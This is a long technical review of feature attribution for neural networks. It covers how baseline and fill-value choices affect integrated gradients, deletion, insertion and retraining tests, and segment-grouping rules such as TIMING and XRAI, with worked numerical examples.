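The main result is that small random changes to the image altered the map far less than with integrated gradients. The largest change was about 1,600 to 16,000 times smaller. Much of this gap probably reflects the size of the scores, because a method that gives every pixel a small score has little to change. On a measure that corrects for size, the method was 4 to 84 times more stable. Even that is hard to interpret, since with a very large τ every pixel gets the same score, which makes the map very stable but useless. Insertion and deletion scores were about level with the strongest competitor, so the extra stability didn't come with a worse ranking of pixels.

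### Does a better path make the baseline less important?

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* also compares baselines for the guided and spectral methods, using 500 ImageNet photographs and ResNet18. The numbers are DiffID scores, and the range is the highest score minus the lowest.

| Method | All zeros | Mean colour | Blurred input | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
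| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

The spectral method's score depends least on the baseline, which is good evidence that a different path can compensate for a poor baseline on this network. But its lead over ordinary integrated gradients shrinks from 0.189 with an all-zeros baseline to 0.010 with a blurred one, and Guided Integrated Gradients scores slightly higher than it does when the baseline is the mean colour. Much of the apparent benefit of a better path could therefore come from a better baseline. The same may be true of Blur Integrated Gradients, which scored 0.312 in the paper's main comparison on this network, while the ordinary method scored 0.304 with a blurred baseline.

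The maps can also change while the score stays steady. Suppose a network can recognise a dog equally well from its ears or its snout. A map that ranks the ears first and one that ranks the snout first could have the same DiffID even if they share none of their top pixels. Checking whether an explanation changes with the baseline therefore requires comparing the maps themselves, for example by correlating their pixel rankings.

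## How tests of attributions depend on the fill value

Most scores that researchers use to compare baselines and paths come from deletion and insertion tests. Researchers rely on these tests because they have no correct attribution to compare with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who already knew what mattered to a network would not need to estimate it.

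Looking at attribution maps is a poor substitute for testing them. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a network trained to recognise handwritten digits on a variant of a data set called decoy MNIST. In the training images, the brightness of the top left corner encodes the answer, from 0 for the digit 0 through 85 for a 3 to 255 for a 9. The network is more than 99 per cent accurate and relies heavily on the corner, which Sturmfels and colleagues confirmed by removing the patch from the test images. Expected gradients highlights the corner, but most people would probably prefer the map from an edge detector, which outlines the digit without using the network at all.

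A planted clue like this gives a partial ground truth. Sarpong and Commey describe the same approach for text, where researchers insert words that give away the label, check that the model uses them, and see whether they rank near the top of the attribution. But this works only for planted clues. For an ordinary model, researchers remove or restore features and watch how the output changes. A removed pixel still needs some value, so researchers again have to choose how to represent a missing feature.

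### Eleven fill values

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how much the fill value matters. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, an image network, with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 fill values:

| Source of the fill | What replaces a removed pixel |
|---|---|
| A single colour | zero, the data set's mean or median colour, or a random colour |
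| Noise | uniform or Gaussian noise |
| The image's own pixels | the image's mean colour, or pixels shuffled locally or across the whole image |
| The image's wave patterns | a version of the image with the strengths or phases of its wave patterns scrambled |

The methods' ranking by deletion score changed greatly with the fill value. It was just as unreliable on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, in a test with nine fill values and 6,000 explanations. Someone who wanted to promote a method could therefore look for a fill value that favors it. The ranking by DiffID, which subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score, also changed with the fill value in a test with 10 fill values and 12 methods.

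Some comparisons between methods depend less on the fill value. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) scored three methods on ConvNeXt, another image network, using three fill values. Each score is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

| Fill | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
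| Zero | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The three methods rank in the same order in every row, although the lead of RISE over integrated gradients shrinks from 0.128 with noise to 0.038 with blur. Ra-NEM, Møller and colleagues' own method, trains a second network to do well on this kind of test using these same three kinds of fill, so its lead comes partly from that training. A ranking of three methods is also much more likely to stay the same than a ranking of 15.

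### Why the ranking changes

Picard and colleagues show that the instability occurs even in a linear model. An example is f(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, which equals 12 at the input (1, 2, 5).

| Feature | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 3 |
| x₂ | 2 | 4 |
| x₃ | 1 | 5 |

Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same scores as gradient times input. The plain gradient ranks the features in the opposite order. The next table gives the output after each deletion, with the sum in brackets. A lower sum is better. The noise rows show averages.

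| Fill | Gradient order: x₁, x₂, x₃ | Integrated gradients order: x₃, x₂, x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9, 5, 0 (14) | 7, 3, 0 (10) |
| Add noise between −1 and 0 | 10.5, 9.5, 9 (29) | 11.5, 10.5, 9 (31) |
| Add noise between 0 and 1 | 13.5, 14.5, 15 (43) | 12.5, 13.5, 15 (41) |

With zero fill, deleting a feature lowers the output by the feature's weight times its value, so integrated gradients ranks the features better. Adding noise between −1 and 0 instead lowers every feature by ½ on average, whatever its value. The output then falls by half the feature's weight on average, so the plain gradient ranks the features better.

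Picard and colleagues state the result for all linear models. With zero fill, gradient times input, integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion (which replaces one feature at a time and records the drop) get the best possible deletion score. With added noise, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do. But their proof for noise contains a sign error. They use noise between 0 and 1, which raises the features on average, and the gradient's order then does worse (last row of the table). The result holds for noise that lowers the features. If the noise averages to zero, the expected output never changes and all orders tie.

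In a linear model, replacing xᵢ with a fill value cᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − cᵢ), which is exactly the score from integrated gradients with baseline c. So in a deletion test that uses c as the fill, no baseline can do better than c. We therefore can't use a deletion test to decide which baseline best represents missingness, because whoever chose the fill value already assumed an answer.

Deep networks are not linear, but they show signs of the same effect. Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on 1,000 correctly classified photographs by replacing the highest-scoring pixels with either the mean colour or a blurred copy of the image. Training examples and uniform noise beat most other baselines. The blurred baseline did as well as these two when the fill was also blurred, with the same blur width. They wondered whether a noise fill would similarly help the uniform-noise baseline,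 but did not test this.

A second test replaced a box around the attribution map's centre of mass, because the neighbours of a single deleted pixel reveal much of what it contained. All the baselines then did about equally well, and only slightly better than a map of random noise. This is probably because photographers tend to put the object in the middle, which is also where a random map's centre of mass lies. The test therefore provides little evidence about any of the baselines.

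The baseline may also match the fill in a larger comparison. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, tested 15 methods on three sets of photographs and two networks. Averaging integrated gradients over 16 Gaussian-noise baselines gave a mean deletion score of 0.090 (lower is better), compared with 0.174 for expected gradients with training examples and 0.264 for a black baseline. The fill was the mean colour of the training images. The noise averages to mid-grey, which is probably close to that colour, so in a linear model the noise would be nearly the ideal baseline for this test. This match is unlikely to explain the whole lead, because the noise-averaged maps also changed the most when the class to be explained changed, and that test needs no fill value.

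### Why insertion looks steadier

On ResNet50, the insertion ranking changed much less with the fill value than the deletion ranking did. This is odd, because in a linear model insertion depends on the fill value just as much as deletion does. On the vision transformer, the insertion ranking was less steady.

Picard and colleagues trace the steadiness to out-of-distribution images. At each step of both tests, they measured the distance between the network's internal representation of the altered image and that of the nearest training image. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far out of distribution, whereas deletion reached 80 per cent of its score while the images were still mostly in distribution.

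Deletion starts from a real photograph, and the output is highest in the first few steps. Insertion starts from an image that is all fill, and a method scores well if the first pixels it restores quickly make the image recognisable to the network. How well a method does this seems to depend little on the fill. The steady ranking may therefore reflect how the network responds to strange, partly restored images more than which features it uses in a real photograph, so I would not take it as evidence that insertion is the more reliable test.

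Sturmfels and colleagues note that the paths of integrated gradients and expected gradients also pass through out-of-distribution images. Anyone who rejects a deletion test because it uses such images therefore has some reason to doubt the attributions from these methods as well.

### Looking for a better fill value

A good fill value would remove the information in a region and still leave an image that resembles the training data. None of the 11 fills that Picard and colleagues tested did both. They measured removal by how far the network's logits fell, and the fills that removed more information also made the images less like the training data. ResNet50 confidently assigned a class to images made entirely of certain fills, so those fills were not blank to the network.

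Filling the gap with plausible content from an image generator can put the evidence back. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct attribution marks the snow, the test removes it, and the generator fills the gap with more snow. The output hardly changes, so the correct attribution gets a bad score. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), generated fills were sharper than simpler ones at first but developed artefacts once 90 per cent of the pixels were gone.

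The snow objection is weaker when the generator is designed to fill the removed regions with content that lacks the evidence. *IBO* (2024) describes a test on images of tissue samples in which a generator replaces these regions with healthy tissue. The resulting ranking of attribution methods was much closer to a reference ranking than the rankings from other fills were. But the reference ranking was based on overlap with marked regions, so the agreement is only indirect evidence of faithfulness.

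Picard and colleagues propose a fill value made for the network under test. A program starts with an image that has the mix of coarse and fine detail typical of the training data. It then adjusts the phases of the image's wave patterns until the activations entering the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible, so that the layer's output depends almost entirely on its constant terms. The resulting images look very different across networks, which supports the view that no single image is empty for all of them.

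This fill balanced removal against staying in distribution better than the other 11. It resembles Tan's maximum-entropy baseline and has a similar weakness, since the search may not find the best image. The experiments also don't show that rankings based on this fill are closer to the truth, because that would require a ground truth, which isn't available.

### Retraining the network

Retraining tests deal with unfamiliar images by making them familiar. Hooker and colleagues call their version ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

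1. Compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels, from 10 to 90 per cent, with the mean colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

A larger loss of accuracy counts in favour of the attribution method. Results on ImageNet make a strong case for retraining. ResNet50 was 76.7 per cent accurate with intact photographs. With 90 per cent of the pixels replaced at random, the original network's accuracy was 0.5 per cent, but a retrained network reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the information needed for the task was still in the images, so missing information can't explain why the original network's accuracy fell so far.

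Integrated gradients did worse than random on this test. Removing its top pixels harmed the retrained networks less than removing random pixels did, on all three data sets and at every level of removal. Hooker and colleagues used a black baseline and only 25 steps, which is probably too few for a large network, and both choices may have contributed to the result. The signs of the scores also mattered, since squaring the scores before ranking the pixels made the method slightly better than random.

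Retraining has a more basic problem when features are correlated. It measures which features carry information about the answer, but a particular model may use only some of them. Suppose a hospital's records give each patient's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a model uses only the Celsius column. A correct attribution gives Celsius all the credit. When the test deletes that column and trains a new model, the new model learns to use Fahrenheit, so accuracy stays the same and the correct attribution looks worthless. Sturmfels and colleagues raise this objection. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is gone, and they test several levels of removal to catch the sudden drop. This helps less when the attribution correctly ranks the unused copy last, because the drop then comes very late.

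The shape of the removed area also affects the score. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs, without using any attributions. Accuracy after retraining was 71 per cent when they removed scattered random pixels and 28 per cent when they removed one random rectangle. A rectangle can hide a whole bird, whereas the value of a scattered pixel can largely be inferred from its neighbours.

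Smoothing an attribution map can improve its score on ROAR, a retraining test. Song and colleagues blurred finished maps, which can't add any information about the network, and the ROAR score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. A segment-based method removes compact blocks, so it may beat a pixel-level method on a retraining test even if its attributions are no more faithful.

### Randomising the weights

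Another check doesn't use a fill value. Researchers replace the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer or all at once, and compute the attributions again. If the attributions hardly change, they can't depend much on what the network has learned. According to Sarpong and Commey, integrated gradients passes this check, while guided backpropagation, an older method that produces sharp, attractive maps, fails it. They call the check necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass and still be of no use.

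Sturmfels and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a sound attribution method must always pass this check, which requires its maps to change when the network's weights are randomised. They scattered noise across images of handwritten digits and made the brightness of the noise encode the digit. One network learned to classify these images with over 99 per cent accuracy, while another, with random weights, did no better than guessing. Expected gradients produced maps that looked the same for both. The method therefore fails the check, although its map for the trained network may well be correct.

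The images were designed to produce this result, and researchers normally run the check on unaltered data. The example still shows that similar maps don't prove a method wrong, since nobody knows how much the two correct maps should differ. A failure on many ordinary images is much stronger evidence against a method than a failure on one unusual data set.

### What a fair comparison has to report

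A comparison of baselines should give the results for each fill value separately and state which fills match which baselines. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports scores averaged over black, mean-colour and blurred fills, which is better than relying on one fill but can hide a reversal. In the linear example, the sums for zero fill and for noise between −1 and 0 average 21.5 for the gradient's order and 20.5 for the integrated gradients order, so integrated gradients comes out ahead even though it lost one of the two tests.

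Readers also need the number of steps and baseline samples, and some evidence that the scores converged. Using the same number of samples for a fixed baseline and a distribution of baselines doesn't make their scores equally accurate.

If two methods differ in both baseline and path, a controlled comparison should change one at a time. Kavak and Wachinger did this for methods that use an image generator to supply a noise baseline and a curved path from it to the photograph. They kept the endpoints and straightened the path, which improved the result or made no detectable difference in 80 of 96 comparisons. They then shuffled the baselines among the photographs, which helped in 33 comparisons and hurt in 7. The benefit of these methods over a black baseline therefore seems to come mostly from the noise, which can be produced without a generator.

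A comparison of groupings should remove the same number of pixels at each step and include a control that assigns random scores to the same segments. Without that control, readers can't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of removing compact blocks. The effect of the fill value also depends on segment size. In *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020), filling each segment with its own mean colour hid less from the network than using one colour throughout, and the difference grew as the segments became smaller. Small segments are nearly uniform, so filling them with their mean colour barely changes them. A test with this fill could make fine segments look less important than coarse ones for a reason unrelated to the attributions.

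*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that tests on text can also penalise a method unfairly when its scores cause more or less information to be lost, and corrects for the expected loss. Deleting the top passage may remove fifty words, while deleting the top word removes one, so a comparison of words with passages should state how much text remains at each step.

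## Two ways of grouping features

A user who wants scores for segments can compute ordinary integrated gradients and then combine the scores within each segment, which takes almost no extra computation. Alternatively, the user can define the path by segment, so that some parts of the input move from their baseline to their actual values while others stay where they are. This also changes the scores of the individual features.

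### Adding the scores after the integral

Take a segment S and replace all its features with a single control, s. At s = 0 they have their baseline values, at s = 1 their actual values, and in between they all move together, with xᵢ(s) = x′ᵢ + s(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). By the chain rule, the slope of the output with respect to s is

Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ, for all i in S

On the straight line from baseline to input, s rises from 0 to 1 at the same rate as α, so the network receives exactly the same inputs as before. The control travels a distance of 1, so its integrated gradient is

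IG_S(x) = ∫₀¹ Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα = Σ IGᵢ(x)

The score of a segment treated as one feature is the sum of its members' scores. This is exact for any segment, even one whose pixels don't touch, and it also holds for the usual approximation with a finite number of steps. A token's score is likewise the sum of the scores of the numbers in its embedding.

A segment's score is the sum of its pixels' scores, so someone can compute the pixel scores once and reuse them to try many segmentations. Sundararajan and colleagues also summed scores over groups of features to explain why a network judged a molecule to be active against a chosen target. Pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46 per cent of the output, and all other pairs −3 per cent. Summing doesn't correct problems in the original scores, however. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores 0, so a completely black segment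 does too.

### Merging features under the Shapley value

Merging features before computing Shapley values can give a different result from adding their separate scores afterwards. This happens, for example, with f = x₁x₂x₃ when the baseline is all zeros and the input is all ones.

- Under integrated gradients, the slope with respect to x₁ is x₂x₃, which is α² on the line. Its average is 1/3, and the other two features get the same.
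- Under the Shapley value, the output stays at 0 until the last feature switches. Each feature is last in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3.

Sun and Sundararajan (2011) explain this agreement in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*. They prove that the two methods always agree on a function if and only if it is the sum of a multilinear part, in which no feature has an exponent above 1, and an additive part, which adds up functions of one feature each.

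If x₁ and x₂ are merged into one feature s, both equal s along the path, so the function becomes s²x₃, which is no longer multilinear. Its slope with respect to s is 2sx₃, which equals 2α² on the line and averages 2/3. The Shapley value of s is 1/2, because there are now only two features to switch and each is last in half of the orders.

| Method | x₁ and x₂ scored separately, then added | x₁ and x₂ merged first | x₃ before the merger | x₃ after the merger |
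|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The exponents explain the first row. As Lundstrom and Razaviyayn showed, integrated gradients divides the credit for such a product in proportion to the exponents, which are now 2 and 1. The Shapley value does not depend on the exponents, so x₃ gains credit only because the other two features are grouped.

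The gap can be much larger. For a product of n features, a merged group of k gets k/n under integrated gradients and 1/(n − k + 1) under the Shapley value. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009) gives the second formula for voters who all have to agree. If nine of ten features are merged, the group gets 0.9 under integrated gradients and 0.5 under the Shapley value. Merging can also raise a group's Shapley value. If the output is 1 whenever at least two of three features are present, each feature gets 1/3 separately, but a merged pair gets 1 because it is sufficient without the third feature.

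*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) attributes the discrepancy to interactions among three or more features, some inside the group and some outside it. A product of one feature inside the group and one outside it causes no discrepancy. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) prove in *groupShapley* that merging features first gives the same result as adding their individual values afterwards if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. Otherwise they recommend merging first, which also saves computation. Going from 50 features to 5 groups cuts the number of terms in the Shapley formula by a factor of more than 10¹³.

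Definitions of a group's share differ. The formula in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) gives a group only one feature's share of each interaction it takes part in. Under this formula, x₁ and x₂ together get 1/3 in the three-feature product, so Shapley-based methods can give this pair 2/3, 1/2 or 1/3.

Integrated gradients avoids this choice. Economists have used a similar property to single out the Aumann-Shapley method, the counterpart of integrated gradients in cost sharing. According to *Aumann-Shapley Pricing* (2004), when goods come in indivisible units, it is the only method that satisfies two standard axioms and under which participants never gain by merging or splitting their demands. This property is an advantage for photographs, because an object's score should not depend on how the user has divided up the background.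 It is less attractive when a tokenizer has cut one word into two pieces that are both needed. In the product example, the split word would get 2/3 and an equally necessary whole word 1/3, which looks like double counting.

### Sums, means and absolute values

The derivation supports only the signed sum, but researchers also combine scores in other ways. Suppose a prediction has three segments:

- A has four features, with scores of 0.6, −0.5, 0.3 and −0.3.
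- B has one feature, with a score of 0.2.
- C has 25 features, with a score of 0.02 each.

| Rule | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | C, B, A |
| Mean | 0.025 | 0.2 | 0.02 | B, A, C |
| Sum of absolute values | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | A, C, B |
| Sum of absolute values, divided by the square root of the size | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.1 | A, B, C |

The four rules produce four different rankings from the same scores. Only the signed sum keeps completeness, because its segment scores add up to 0.8, the change in the output. Multiplying each mean by its segment's size restores completeness for the mean. The absolute values add up to 2.4, three times the change in the output. Dividing by the square root gives a total of 1.15, which has no clear meaning.

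The rules also treat segment size differently. If a segment becomes four times as large and all its features have the same score, both kinds of sum quadruple, the square-root rule doubles the score, and the mean stays the same. The image method XRAI uses a mean, the score per area. The square-root rule comes from *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (Wang, Liu and Ren, 2026), which uses it to prevent a bias towards longer segments, but the rule only weakens that bias. The mean can undervalue large segments, because a few decisive pixels count for little if their segment also contains a lot of plain background.

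Group size also matters when converting scores for whole intervals of a time series into scores for individual time points. Copying an interval's score to each of its points inflates the total, while dividing the score by the interval's length preserves it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) found that dividing improved the explanations on most data sets, especially where the intervals had very different lengths. If all intervals are equally long, dividing doesn't change the ranking of the points.

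Segment A contains the four strongest scores in the input, yet it ranks last by signed sum because they nearly cancel. A signed sum near 0 can mean either that nothing in the segment mattered or that strong positive and negative scores cancelled. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, Sundararajan and colleagues found negative scores inside the lesions and positive scores around their edges, so a segment that covers a whole lesion could score close to 0 even though the lesion affects the output. The −3 per cent for unbonded atom pairs is ambiguous in the same way.

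Wang and colleagues use absolute values to prevent this cancellation. They also report each segment's consistency, which is the magnitude of its signed sum divided by its sum of absolute values. Consistency is 0.06 for A and 1 for B and C.

However, taking absolute values also stops noise from cancelling. If 10,000 background pixels have scores that alternate between 0.001 and −0.001, their signed sum is 0 and their absolute sum is 10. The result also depends on when the program takes absolute values. A pixel with scores of 0.3, −0.2 and 0 in its three colour channels adds 0.1 to the segment if the program sums the channels first, and 0.5 if it takes absolute values first. Reporting both the signed and the absolute sum, along with the segment's size, lets a reader spot most of these problems.

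### TIMING: letting intervals shape the path

None of these rules changes what the network receives during the calculation. All features change together along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so the network never receives an input with one interval intact and another missing.

*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) identifies two problems with using integrated gradients on time series. With the usual baseline of zeros, every point on the line from baseline to input is a scaled-down copy of the whole series. The relations between time steps stay the same, so the gradients don't show how the model responds when a pattern breaks up. The scaled-down copies may also be out-of-distribution.

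Their method, also called TIMING, holds random intervals at their true values while the rest of the series moves. The mask M has an entry of 1 for each point that moves and 0 for each point that stays, where a point is one measurement d at one time t. For a single mask, the score is

MaskingIG_{t,d}(x, M) = x_{t,d} × M_{t,d} × ∫₀¹ ∂F(α(M ⊙ x) + (1 − M) ⊙ x)/∂x_{t,d} dα

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. TIMING averages this score over the random masks in which the point moves:

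TIMING_{t,d}(x) = E[MaskingIG_{t,d}(x, M) | M_{t,d} = 1]

Computing a full integral for every mask would be slow. The average and the integral can change places, however, so the program draws a new mask at each position α instead:

1. Multiply the whole series by α.
2. Draw 50 random intervals of 10 to 48 time steps, each within one kind of measurement, and restore their true values.
3. Compute the gradient, and use it only for the points that moved.
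4. After the last position, multiply each point's average slope by its value.

The output is still one score per point. The intervals exist only during the calculation and change with every draw, so a user who wants scores for intervals has to choose how to combine the point scores.

### What happens to the axioms

Averaging a feature's attributions over only the masks in which it moves can break completeness. For x₁x₂ at (2, 3), suppose three masks are equally likely: both features move, only x₁ moves, or only x₂ moves. When both move, each gets 3. A feature that moves alone gets 6, because the other already has its full value. Each feature moves in two of the three masks, so its score is (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5. The scores total 9, although the output rises only from 0 to 6.

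Jang and colleagues acknowledge that TIMING isn't complete. This is because it averages only over masks in which the feature moves. An average over all three masks, counting 0 whenever a feature stays, would give attributions of 3 and 3. These sum to the output minus the average output at the starting points, as in expected gradients.

Random intervals cover the middle of a series more often than its ends, so points in the middle move less often. If every point moved equally often, the two averages would rank the points identically. TIMING's average corrects for the difference but loses completeness.

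Jang and colleagues prove that sensitivity and implementation invariance still hold. Dummy and linearity should also hold for a fixed output class, because the masks don't depend on the model. Symmetry can fail. For example, if the program always holds an interval of two steps fixed in a series of three, the middle step is in every possible interval, so its value never changes. It gets no credit even in the model x₁x₂x₃, which is symmetric in all three steps. Such a zero doesn't show that the step has no effect on the model's output, so the interval settings have to suit the length of the series.

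### CPD, CPP and the results

Jang and colleagues also argue that the usual tests are unfair to attributions with signs. If a test removes the 50 highest-ranked points at once, points that raised the output can cancel points that lowered it, just as they do in a signed sum. Their cumulative prediction difference, CPD, removes points one at a time, starting with the largest absolute score, and adds up the changes along the way:

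CPD = Σₖ ‖F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)‖₁, for k = 0, …, K − 1

Here xₖ is the series without its k highest-ranked points, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes in all class probabilities. Suppose that, with two classes, removing the first point raises one class's probability from 0.5 to 0.7 and removing the second lowers it back to 0.5. The net change is 0, but CPD is 0.8. A high CPD is good. The companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation (CPP), starts with the lowest-ranked points, so a low CPP is good.

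CPD increases whenever the prediction changes, in either direction. A method could therefore inflate its score by alternately removing points with positive and negative attributions, so Jang and colleagues don't allow methods to use signs to order the points. CPD would also increase if the model gave erratic outputs on partly removed series because they are out of distribution. The test also still needs a value to replace the removed points.

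The main experiment uses MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. The network predicts whether a patient will die in hospital from 32 measurements over 48 hours. With 50 points removed and zero as the fill, the results were:

| Method | CPD |
|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.366 |
| Integrated gradients, ranked by absolute score | 0.342 |
| Integrated gradients, ranked by signed score | 0.248 |
| Extrmask, which learns which points to mask | 0.204 |

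Keeping or dropping the signs when ranking the points made a much bigger difference than changing the path. TIMING leads the unsigned ranking by 0.024 (7 per cent), about the standard error of each score (0.021). A more conventional test removes a tenth of the points at once and counts how often the prediction stays the same. On that test, the two scored 0.975 and 0.974.

Jang and colleagues repeated the comparison on six data sets, removing 10 per cent of the points and trying both an average value and zero as replacements.

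| Data | Integrated gradients, average fill | TIMING, average fill | Integrated gradients, zero fill | TIMING, zero fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care (MIMIC-III) | 0.243 | 0.250 | 0.549 | 0.597 |
| Physical activities | 0.448 | 0.463 | 0.573 | 0.602 |
| Boiler faults | 0.759 | 1.259 | 0.752 | 1.578 |
| Epileptic seizures | 0.052 | 0.057 | 0.054 | 0.060 |
| Faulty silicon wafers | 0.500 | 0.674 | 0.500 | 0.674 |
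| Freezer power use | 0.405 | 0.409 | 0.405 | 0.409 |

TIMING leads in every case, but by a wide margin only for boilers and wafers. The zero fill also matches the zero baseline that both methods use, which may favour them over the others in the comparison.

On a synthetic data set where the important points were known, TIMING identified them hardly better than integrated gradients did (precision 0.926 against 0.918, recall 0.434 against 0.433). ContraLSP, a rival method, reached a precision of 0.970 and a recall of 0.851. Jang and colleagues reply that a trained network may not use the points that the data's designers made important. This objection is fair, but without the synthetic test, the evidence for TIMING comes mainly from CPD and CPP, which Jang and colleagues designed themselves.

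### Do the intervals help, or only the randomness?

To separate these effects, Jang and colleagues tried a version in which each point moves or stays independently of its neighbours. They ran it on MIMIC-III with the probability of moving set to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The table gives this version's best result for each fill, again with 50 points removed.

| What stays at its true value | Average fill | Zero fill |
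|---|---|---|
| Nothing (integrated gradients) | 0.172 | 0.342 |
| Random points | 0.175 | 0.354 |
| Random intervals (TIMING) | 0.177 | 0.366 |

With the zero fill, half of the gain comes from holding random points and half from holding intervals. The comparison is reasonable because the default intervals leave roughly 40 per cent of the points free to move, which is within the range of the random-point settings. But the differences are again small relative to the standard errors, which are about 0.011 for the average fill and 0.021 for the zero fill. No such comparison exists for the boiler data, where the intervals might have shown a clearer benefit.

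When intervals could last at most 10 hours, CPD was between 0.345 and 0.358, much the same as with random points. It reached 0.366 only when intervals could last up to 48 hours. The records are 48 hours long, so the longest intervals hold one measurement, such as blood pressure, fixed for the whole period. Part of the gain may therefore come from separating the measurements from each other rather than from preserving patterns in time.

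An AI agent has since beaten TIMING on a task from the TIMING paper. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave an agent based on GPT-5 the data, tests and comparison methods from five papers, including TIMING's, but withheld each paper's own method. The run that beat TIMING was the only one of the agent's 15 runs across the five papers that improved on the comparison methods.

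### Restoring segments in random order

*What Places an Action Boundary?* (Lan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses segments to shape the path while preserving completeness. It attributes a network's predictions of when an action in a video starts and ends to short snippets of the video. The method starts with an average snippet in every position and restores the true snippets in a random order. Every order is a path from the same baseline to the full input, so completeness holds for the attributions from each order and for their average over many orders.

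For the start and end of an action, the program keeps neighbouring snippets together. It shuffles groups of adjacent snippets, then shuffles the snippets within each group. Otherwise, a half-restored video would contain many artificial jumps between real and average snippets, which could affect where the network places a boundary. To explain a boundary, Lan and colleagues also mix in scores from baselines that remove only the snippets next to it, so the mixed scores no longer add up to a single difference in output.

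A setting w controls how much the restorations overlap. At w = 1, all snippets move together, which gives ordinary integrated gradients. As w approaches 0, the snippets move one at a time, and the scores approach the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for features in fixed groups.

In the product x₁x₂x₃ with x₁ and x₂ as one group, x₃ comes last in half of the permitted orders, so it gets 1/2, while x₁ and x₂ get 1/4 each. The group gets 1/2 in total, as the merged pair does under the Shapley value, but it gets 2/3 under integrated gradients. The choice of w can therefore change a segment's credit even when the model, baseline and grouping stay the same.

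## XRAI, which ranks image regions

XRAI, from Kapishnikov and colleagues, keeps the straight path of integrated gradients, then groups the pixel scores into image regions and ranks the regions. In their photograph of two goldfinches, the top 3 per cent of the ranked area covers one bird, and the top 10 per cent covers both.

### The algorithm

XRAI first divides the image with Felzenszwalb's algorithm, which treats the pixels as a graph and joins neighbours of similar colour. A scale setting mainly controls the size of the segments. Kapishnikov and colleagues didn't want the attribution to depend on one setting, so XRAI runs the algorithm six times, with scales from 50 to 1,200, and drops segments smaller than 20 pixels. Together, the remaining segments cover the image about six times over. A bird's eye might be its own segment, part of a segment for the head and part of one for the whole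 bird.

Segment borders usually follow edges in the picture, and the scores on the two sides of a thin edge often belong together. The program therefore widens every segment by 5 pixels on every side. This greatly enlarges small segments. A 5 × 5 pixel square becomes about 15 pixels across, with eight or nine times its original area.

The pixel scores come from integrated gradients with the black and white baselines. XRAI then builds up a mask, which is the set of pixels chosen so far:

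1. Start with an empty mask.
2. For each remaining segment, add up the scores of the pixels that are not yet in the mask, and divide by the number of those pixels.
3. Add the segment with the highest result to the mask.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the mask fills the image or no segments remain.

XRAI ranks segments by the order in which they enter the mask. Suppose there are three segments. A has 4 pixels with a total score of 0.40. B contains all of A plus 6 more pixels, which total 0.18. C has 5 pixels, none of them in A or B, with a total of 0.20. The table gives the score per new pixel in each round.

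| Round | A | B | C | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.058 | 0.04 | A |
| 2 | – | 0.03 | 0.04 | C |
| 3 | – | 0.03 | – | the rest of B |

B falls from 0.058 to 0.03 after the first round because its four best pixels are also in A and so are already in the mask. If the program counted them again, B would come second, ahead of C. Since each pixel counts only once, the three additions of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.18 sum to 0.78, the total of the pixel scores.

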